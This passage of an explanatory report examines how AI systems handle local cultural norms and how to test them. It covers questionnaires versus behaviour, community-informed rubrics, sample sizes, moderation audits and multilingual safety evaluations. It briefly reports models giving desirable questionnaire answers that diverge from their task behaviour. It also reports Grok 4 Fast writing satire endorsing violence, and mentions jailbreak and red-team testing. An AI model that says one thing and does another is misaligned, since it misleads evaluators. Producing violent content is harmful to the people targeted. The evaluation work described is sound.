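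The study also covers only ten places, which the Board picked partly because they were well-known examples, and it tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots most people use. It can't show how the models would respond to someone writing in Thai from Bangkok. But "local norms" can mean the norms of the user or those of the place the user is asking about, and the study does separate the two, because a model that followed Australian norms would have written the flyers.

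### Choosing a standard

Developers need a standard for deciding when to adapt a system to local norms if they want to avoid both cultural blindness and excessive deference. The table shows how four possible standards apply to three requests.

| Standard | Flyer against Thailand's king, requested in Australia | The same flyer, requested in Thailand | Advice on moving in with ageing parents |
|---|---|---|---|
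| International human rights law | Write it | Write it, with a warning about the legal risk | Leaves most of the question open |
| Local law | Write it | Refuse | Leaves most of the question open |
| Local opinion | Write it, unless most Australians object | Refuse, if most Thais object | Follow the majority view |
| User choice | Write it | Write it | Follow the user's priorities |

The Oversight Board favours human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects political criticism, and the UN committee that interprets it considers laws against criticising authority incompatible with it. Under UN principles for business, companies should also look for ways to honour human rights when local law conflicts with them. This standard is clear about flyers and domestic violence. It is little help with etiquette, such as whether to accept a cup of tea in Tehran, and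 most cultural errors are closer to this kind of question.

Companies can't simply ignore local law. Defamation remains a crime in 160 countries, according to UNESCO figures that the Board cites. Social media companies sometimes limit the reach of such laws by geo-blocking, which means hiding a post only in the country that bans it. An LLM provider could likewise restrict an answer only in that country. The Board wants providers to tell users which law or government request caused a refusal, so that a person in Bangkok, for example, would at least know why they didn't get an answer.

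Most tests of cultural alignment measure local opinion, which has the least authority of the four. A system can use it to guess what an unknown user wants, but not to justify overruling someone who has said they want something else.

User choice suits personal advice best, because the person who chooses also lives with most of the consequences. It works less well when the output affects others. Grok 4 Fast, whose developer says it aims to maximise user control, wrote all the political criticism the Board requested. However, it also wrote satire depicting or endorsing violence against the authorities in 35 per cent of cases. A health office can't ask every reader of a poster what they prefer, so it has to rely on what it knows about the district. In moderation, the author of a post and the person it targets are both users, and when they want opposite things, the platform has to apply a rule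 that at least one of them didn't choose.

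## Tests that would catch these errors

Whichever standard a developer adopts, someone has to test whether the system meets it. Most published tests are far from measuring effects on people's health, posts or families. The table orders five kinds of test by how close they come to measuring harm.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire | A tendency to favour some societies' values | Whether the tendency affects any real task |
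| Knowledge quiz | Missing or wrong facts about a place, custom or treatment | Whether the system uses the facts it knows |
| Task outputs judged by in-culture raters | Drafts, decisions and advice that are wrong or unsuitable | What people do after reading them |
| Field trial | Changes in behaviour or health, compared with an alternative | Rare harms, and harms that appear after the trial ends |
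| Monitoring after release | Errors in real use, including rare ones | Harms nobody reports, and what would have happened without the system |

For the measles post, a questionnaire might show that the model puts individual choice first, and a quiz might show that it doesn't know who gives injections in the district. Finding out that the post ignores the grandmother would require a local parent to read it. Only a trial could show that fewer children got vaccinated as a result. Trials are expensive, so it makes sense to use questionnaires and quizzes to decide where to look more closely. That works only if their results predict what happens in real tasks.

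### Why a questionnaire score is weak evidence

A model's survey scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and the models replied with either a number or the option's wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 across 15 countries, and the format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A model could therefore seem closer to Nigeria or to France depending on which end of the scale came first.

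The instability also appeared in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated which they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (0.77 on the researchers' measure) but almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015). Some results evidently depend much less on the format than others, and researchers can identify them by varying it.

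A missing answer option can even create a bias. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that the model values those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of 11 countries with a four-point scale. When they added a neutral option in the middle, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. The original ranking may still be meaningful, because a model could have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer to such questions and still favour one group when a task forces a choice, such as deciding which of two reported posts a moderator should see first.

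Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries' answers were from one another, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. These figures probably exaggerate the failure, because a model has to pick one option while a country's average usually falls between two. Even a perfect imitation of a typical citizen would therefore be some distance from the average.

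Unstable scores might still predict behaviour on average. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and an older set of moral foundations. Each questionnaire was paired with a task: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white people, and advising on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. Most models' answers were about as stable as people's when the questions were reworded, but many models changed their answers when the order of the options changed. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

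Jung and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores were at best weakly correlated with their behaviour on tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women focused on qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit". Purity scores also predicted models' advice poorly. The comparison covered only 16 models, after one was excluded because it couldn't follow the task instructions. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.4 could arise by chance. The study also used only one task per questionnaire, so a modest link remains possible.

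Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values, and calculated the probability that eight open models assigned to each reply. The ranking of values implied by these probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 with the ranking from a questionnaire, while two versions of the questionnaire correlated with each other at 0.74. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods measure related things.

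One likely reason is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so a model can give the answer it has learned to treat as desirable. When Song and colleagues disguised the items, the models' answers became less consistent. When they had models play people from different demographic groups, the questionnaire answers changed in roughly the ways real groups differ, but the probabilities of the replies didn't change in the same way. Most of the evidence for cultural prompting comes from questionnaires, so it may overstate how much a country prompt changes ordinary advice. However, the probability of a ready-made reply is only an indirect measure of what a model would write itself.

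Other researchers have found the same gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models' choices in everyday scenarios matched their stated values only to a limited extent. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tests for such mismatches across 12 countries and 11 social topics by asking a model about a value and then making it choose between two actions. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), which tests regional models for India, also includes a study in which 115 people wrote with the models' suggestions, because surveys can't show how a mismatch affects users.

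Questionnaires remain the right test when the model's answers will themselves be used, as when researchers use a model in place of survey participants. For other uses, a skew in the answers deserves attention if it persists across formats and wordings, but it isn't evidence that the model writes bad health leaflets. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their test design in advance, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result, and that others try to refute the findings.

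### Letting the audience set the criteria

Raters usually judge only what the questions on the form cover, and outsiders usually write the form. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies the anthropologists' distinction between thin and thick description to tests of AI-generated images. A thin evaluation checks whether the right objects are in the picture, and a thick one examines what the picture means to the people it depicts.

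The researchers worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants wrote requests for images from their own lives, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the resulting images individually, then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants used many criteria besides accuracy, and they judged images partly in light of how others tend to portray their country. A developer's ready-made categories can miss such criteria. For example, skin tone is a common measure of diversity in images, but it isn't an important social distinction everywhere.

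Workshops are slow, and their results are hard to compare across models. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) tries to solve this by turning community members' criteria into yes-or-no questions that can be applied to many images. To keep the list simple, the researchers dropped criteria that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape on its body. The score is easy to use, but it doesn't show that disagreement and applies only to the community that helped write the questions.

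Both studies concern images, but the approach should also work for text. A health office could ask ten parents and grandparents what a vaccination post has to get right, turn the points they agree on into a checklist, and record the rest separately. The checklist might include points that developers would not think of, such as that the post should not sound like an order from the capital.

### What an average hides

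Even a well-designed test can mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose human moderators err on 10 per cent of cases in every language, while an AI system errs on 8.5 per cent in the languages that make up 98 per cent of cases and on 20 per cent in the other languages. The table shows the result for a million cases.

| | Large languages | Small languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
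| Human errors | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| AI errors | 83,300 | 4,000 | 87,300 |

Total errors could fall by 13 per cent even if errors in the small languages doubled. The AI could get 83 per cent of cases in those languages wrong and still make slightly fewer errors overall than humans. Meta's reported 13 per cent improvement would fit this pattern, but it would equally fit an improvement in every language.

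Averages across countries can hide losses in the same way, as Eren and colleagues note of their own prompts.

The remedy is to report each language separately, which takes enough cases in each. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each language is roughly

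n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the required sample in each group is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 432. A slightly more exact formula gives 435. The required sample grows steeply as the difference between the two rates shrinks.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each language |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
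| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,160 |

A test with 30 cases per language, like the comparison of diagnoses in English and Polish, can detect only a drastic failure. Dialects need their own samples, because good results in standard Arabic could hide bad ones in Palestinian Arabic, just as good results in English can hide bad ones in Tamil.

### A test for health messages

A health office could test its measles post in four stages.

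1. Staff collect several drafts of each kind: some from the model with a bare request, some from the model with a description of the district, and some from whoever writes the office's posts now. All have the same medical content and similar length. Staff test every draft or a random selection, since choosing the best ones would hide how often the model fails.
2. Local clinicians who don't know where the drafts came from check them for medical errors and for advice that people in the district can't follow. They reject any draft with a dangerous error, however much readers might like it.
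3. Parents and grandparents read the remaining drafts. Before rating anything, they say in their own words what the post asks them to do and who in their household would decide.
4. A trial compares the kinds of post and counts vaccinations in clinic records.

The clinicians should catch the advice to see a family doctor, and the grandparents should notice that the post leaves them out. The open questions come before the ratings because a rating form can hint at the answers the office wants. The trial then tests whether either error affects vaccination.

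The trial would have to be large. Suppose 5 per cent of unvaccinated children get the injection in the month after the default post, and the office wants to detect a rise to 7 per cent. It would need about 2,200 children in each group if it could assign families individually. But neighbours share posts, so it would be safer to assign whole villages. Families in the same village tend to behave alike, so each extra family adds less information. With 50 children per village and a modest similarity between them (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), the requirement doubles to about 4,400 children, or 88 villages, in each group.

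A district office can't run such a trial, but the WhatsApp trial in Chaco suggests that a health ministry could. An office working alone could stop after the third stage and track clinic attendance, though attendance also changes for other reasons, such as an outbreak.

### A test for content moderation

Testing a moderation system requires two random samples in each language or dialect, one of posts the system removed and one of posts it left up. At least three reviewers who speak the dialect judge each post. They see the surrounding conversation but not the system's decision, which might influence them. They first apply the platform's written rules, then judge separately whether the rule makes sense for that post. Without this second judgment, a test of Meta's old policy on "shaheed" would have counted the removal of many harmless posts as correct.

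Missed harms are harder to sample. To distinguish a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent, reviewers need about 435 rule-breaking posts in each language. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, they would have to read about 43,500 randomly chosen posts to find that many. They can read fewer by sampling more heavily from posts that a classifier rates as doubtful, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They should still read some posts that the classifier rates as harmless, because these may include coded threats.

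Evidence from appeals is easier to collect, but biased. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the European Union (EU) overturned about 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' own procedures. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower.

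Appeals can also make a badly served language look well served. Suppose that a platform removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and that 300 of the removals in each are wrong. In one language, 200 people appeal and 60 win. In the other, only 20 appeal and 6 win, perhaps because they can't read the removal notice. The platform reverses 30 per cent of appeals in both. If it reports reversals per 1,000 removals instead, the second language seems to have a tenth of the errors. The platform would have to check a random sample of removals to find that the error rates are the same. Successful appeals against removals also don't measure how often the platform leaves threats up.

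### A test for advice

To test advice, researchers can keep one dilemma constant and vary the user's country, language and stated values one at a time. The case of the 35-year-old whose ageing parents want them to move in would work well.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Country | Not stated, India, Germany |
| Language | English, Hindi, German |
| Stated values | None, "we decide such things as a family", "I make my own decisions" |

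This gives 27 combinations. A model would answer each one 20 times, across several wordings of the question, for a total of 540 answers. Jeripity Venkata's audit varied country and language in this way but not users' stated values, which matter most for judging whether the advice respects the person.

If the advice changes when only the language changes, the system is inferring the user's values from their language. If the advice doesn't change when the user's stated values change, the system isn't using them. Some differences between countries should remain, because home care costs and legal duties differ between India and Germany. But if other parts of the advice still change with the country after users have said what they value, the system is overriding those values with assumptions based on nationality.

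People of different ages from both countries then rate the answers without knowing which version of the question produced them. They should say whether they like each answer, which considerations it puts first and what it leaves out. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, which collected values and responses from more than 700 people in four cultures, explains why preferences alone are not enough. Similar answers can rest on different priorities. For example, two answers might both advise against moving in, one because the user's career comes first and the other because the parents need a nurse. A preference for one answer also reflects both agreement with its values and other qualities, such as clear writing.

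Another version should mention that the father used to beat the user. A reply that still urges family duty fails the test, whatever most people in either country think about living with parents. Researchers should also record whether the chatbot asks a question before giving advice, since a test that allows only one reply penalises chatbots that ask.

### Raters who disagree and AI judges

Raters from the same country often disagree, as the hate speech datasets showed, so a test should report the spread of judgments within each group as well as the majority verdict. Instead of counting votes, Skorski and Landowska estimated each rater's reliability from how raters disagreed. This helps when some raters are careless, but the method assumes that each text has one true label. If a minority consistently reads a word differently, the calculation could treat them as unreliable. Analysing each group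 separately would reduce this risk.

Using an LLM as the judge is much cheaper than paying people, but the LLM may share the bias being tested for. Choosing a judge from a different company only partly guards against this, since many models are trained on similar text.

Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere checked one LLM judge against human annotators in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, but on at most 5 per cent in four other languages. Plentiful digital text, which Japanese and Mandarin both have, therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable judge.

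The most common problem was an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user asked about using a lock of a named man's hair for a DNA test. The answer explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted it because of the warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged a breach of privacy. The Cantonese annotators also reported that the judge did not consider regional context.

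AI judges do worse on some questions than on others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one study in which GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.42 for whether a text assumed someone's gender, but only 0.03, barely better than chance, for overall quality. In another study, GPT-4o was better at judging grammar and Llama 3.3 70B at judging cultural knowledge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers should validate both the judge and its instructions in each language before relying on them. In practice, people would label a few hundred answers per language, and the judge would take over only where it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another.

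### Leaked questions and cost

Test questions that are available online can end up in a model's training data, which may inflate its score. This is especially likely with moral questionnaires, which psychologists have published and discussed for years. Jung and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording every statement. Testers can also keep some questions secret and write new ones for each round. A much higher score on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones would suggest that the model had seen the old ones in training. However, outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair to the cultures they cover.

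Paying raters need not cost much. If three people each judge 435 posts at two minutes a post, they work about 44 hours in total. At 25 dollars an hour, the rate the Somali American teenagers earned for helping with the health ads, their pay comes to about 1,100 dollars per language. Recruiting and training people costs more, and moderators who read abuse all day also need psychological support. Looking for missed harms could take hundreds of hours per language. These sums are small for a large platform but may be too much for a district health office. Such an office could share its test material and results with neighbouring districts.

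### Tests in official use

The test by the government institutes is the broadest official multilingual exercise so far. Vij and colleagues used over 6,000 newly translated prompts to check whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would help with crimes, violate privacy or copyright, or let users trick them into breaking their rules (jailbreaking). Human annotators found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were usually a little worse in other languages than in English, though for privacy the English results were worse. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest.

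This was a test of safeguards, not of cultural fit, and most results come from a single run with few annotators. But it shows why translating an English test isn't enough. One prompt, about copying *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether models would help violate copyright. The Cantonese annotators worked in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired, so helping was legal. The models also tended to phrase refusals politely rather than bluntly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a test that looks only for "I can't help with that" would miss some of their refusals.

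The institutes belong to a ten-member international network that includes the United States and the United Kingdom. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Regional red-teaming, in which local people try to make a system fail, can find errors that translated prompts miss. Investigators used this approach when they submitted hateful advertisements to Meta in India, and native speakers wrote similar test material for safety filters in Southeast Asia. Red-teamers look for weak points, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter the same errors. The main multilingual and African health benchmarks are mostly exams, so they test a model's health knowledge rather than the messages it writes for patients.

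The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to compulsory monitoring. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU have to publish moderation figures twice a year. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The Commission says these reports have to include the accuracy of automated moderation. Article 42 requires a breakdown by official EU language, which leaves out Arabic and other languages that many Europeans use online.

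The data that platforms publish about moderation have serious gaps. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Platforms also submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and these eight submitted 630 million records in six months. But the records don't identify the posts, so outsiders can count removals but can't check whether any were right.

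Independent auditors could check for these errors. The DSA requires the largest platforms to hire an auditor at least once a year, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains, but platforms supply some of the benchmarks that auditors use. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviews the first 19 audits. On the duty to assess and reduce risks to society, auditors mostly checked whether the platforms had the right procedures and documents. They gave no opinion on this duty for four platforms that the Commission was already investigating, including Facebook and Instagram.

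Only X received negative opinions on it. X declined to follow the auditor's recommendations and hired another firm, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation. Negative opinions across all duties fell from 11 per cent in the first year to 6 per cent in the second, according to KPMG figures in Compact. KPMG audits some of these platforms, and a platform can replace a critical auditor, so the fall is weak evidence of better moderation. An auditor with access to the posts could instead draw random samples in each language and have local reviewers judge them.
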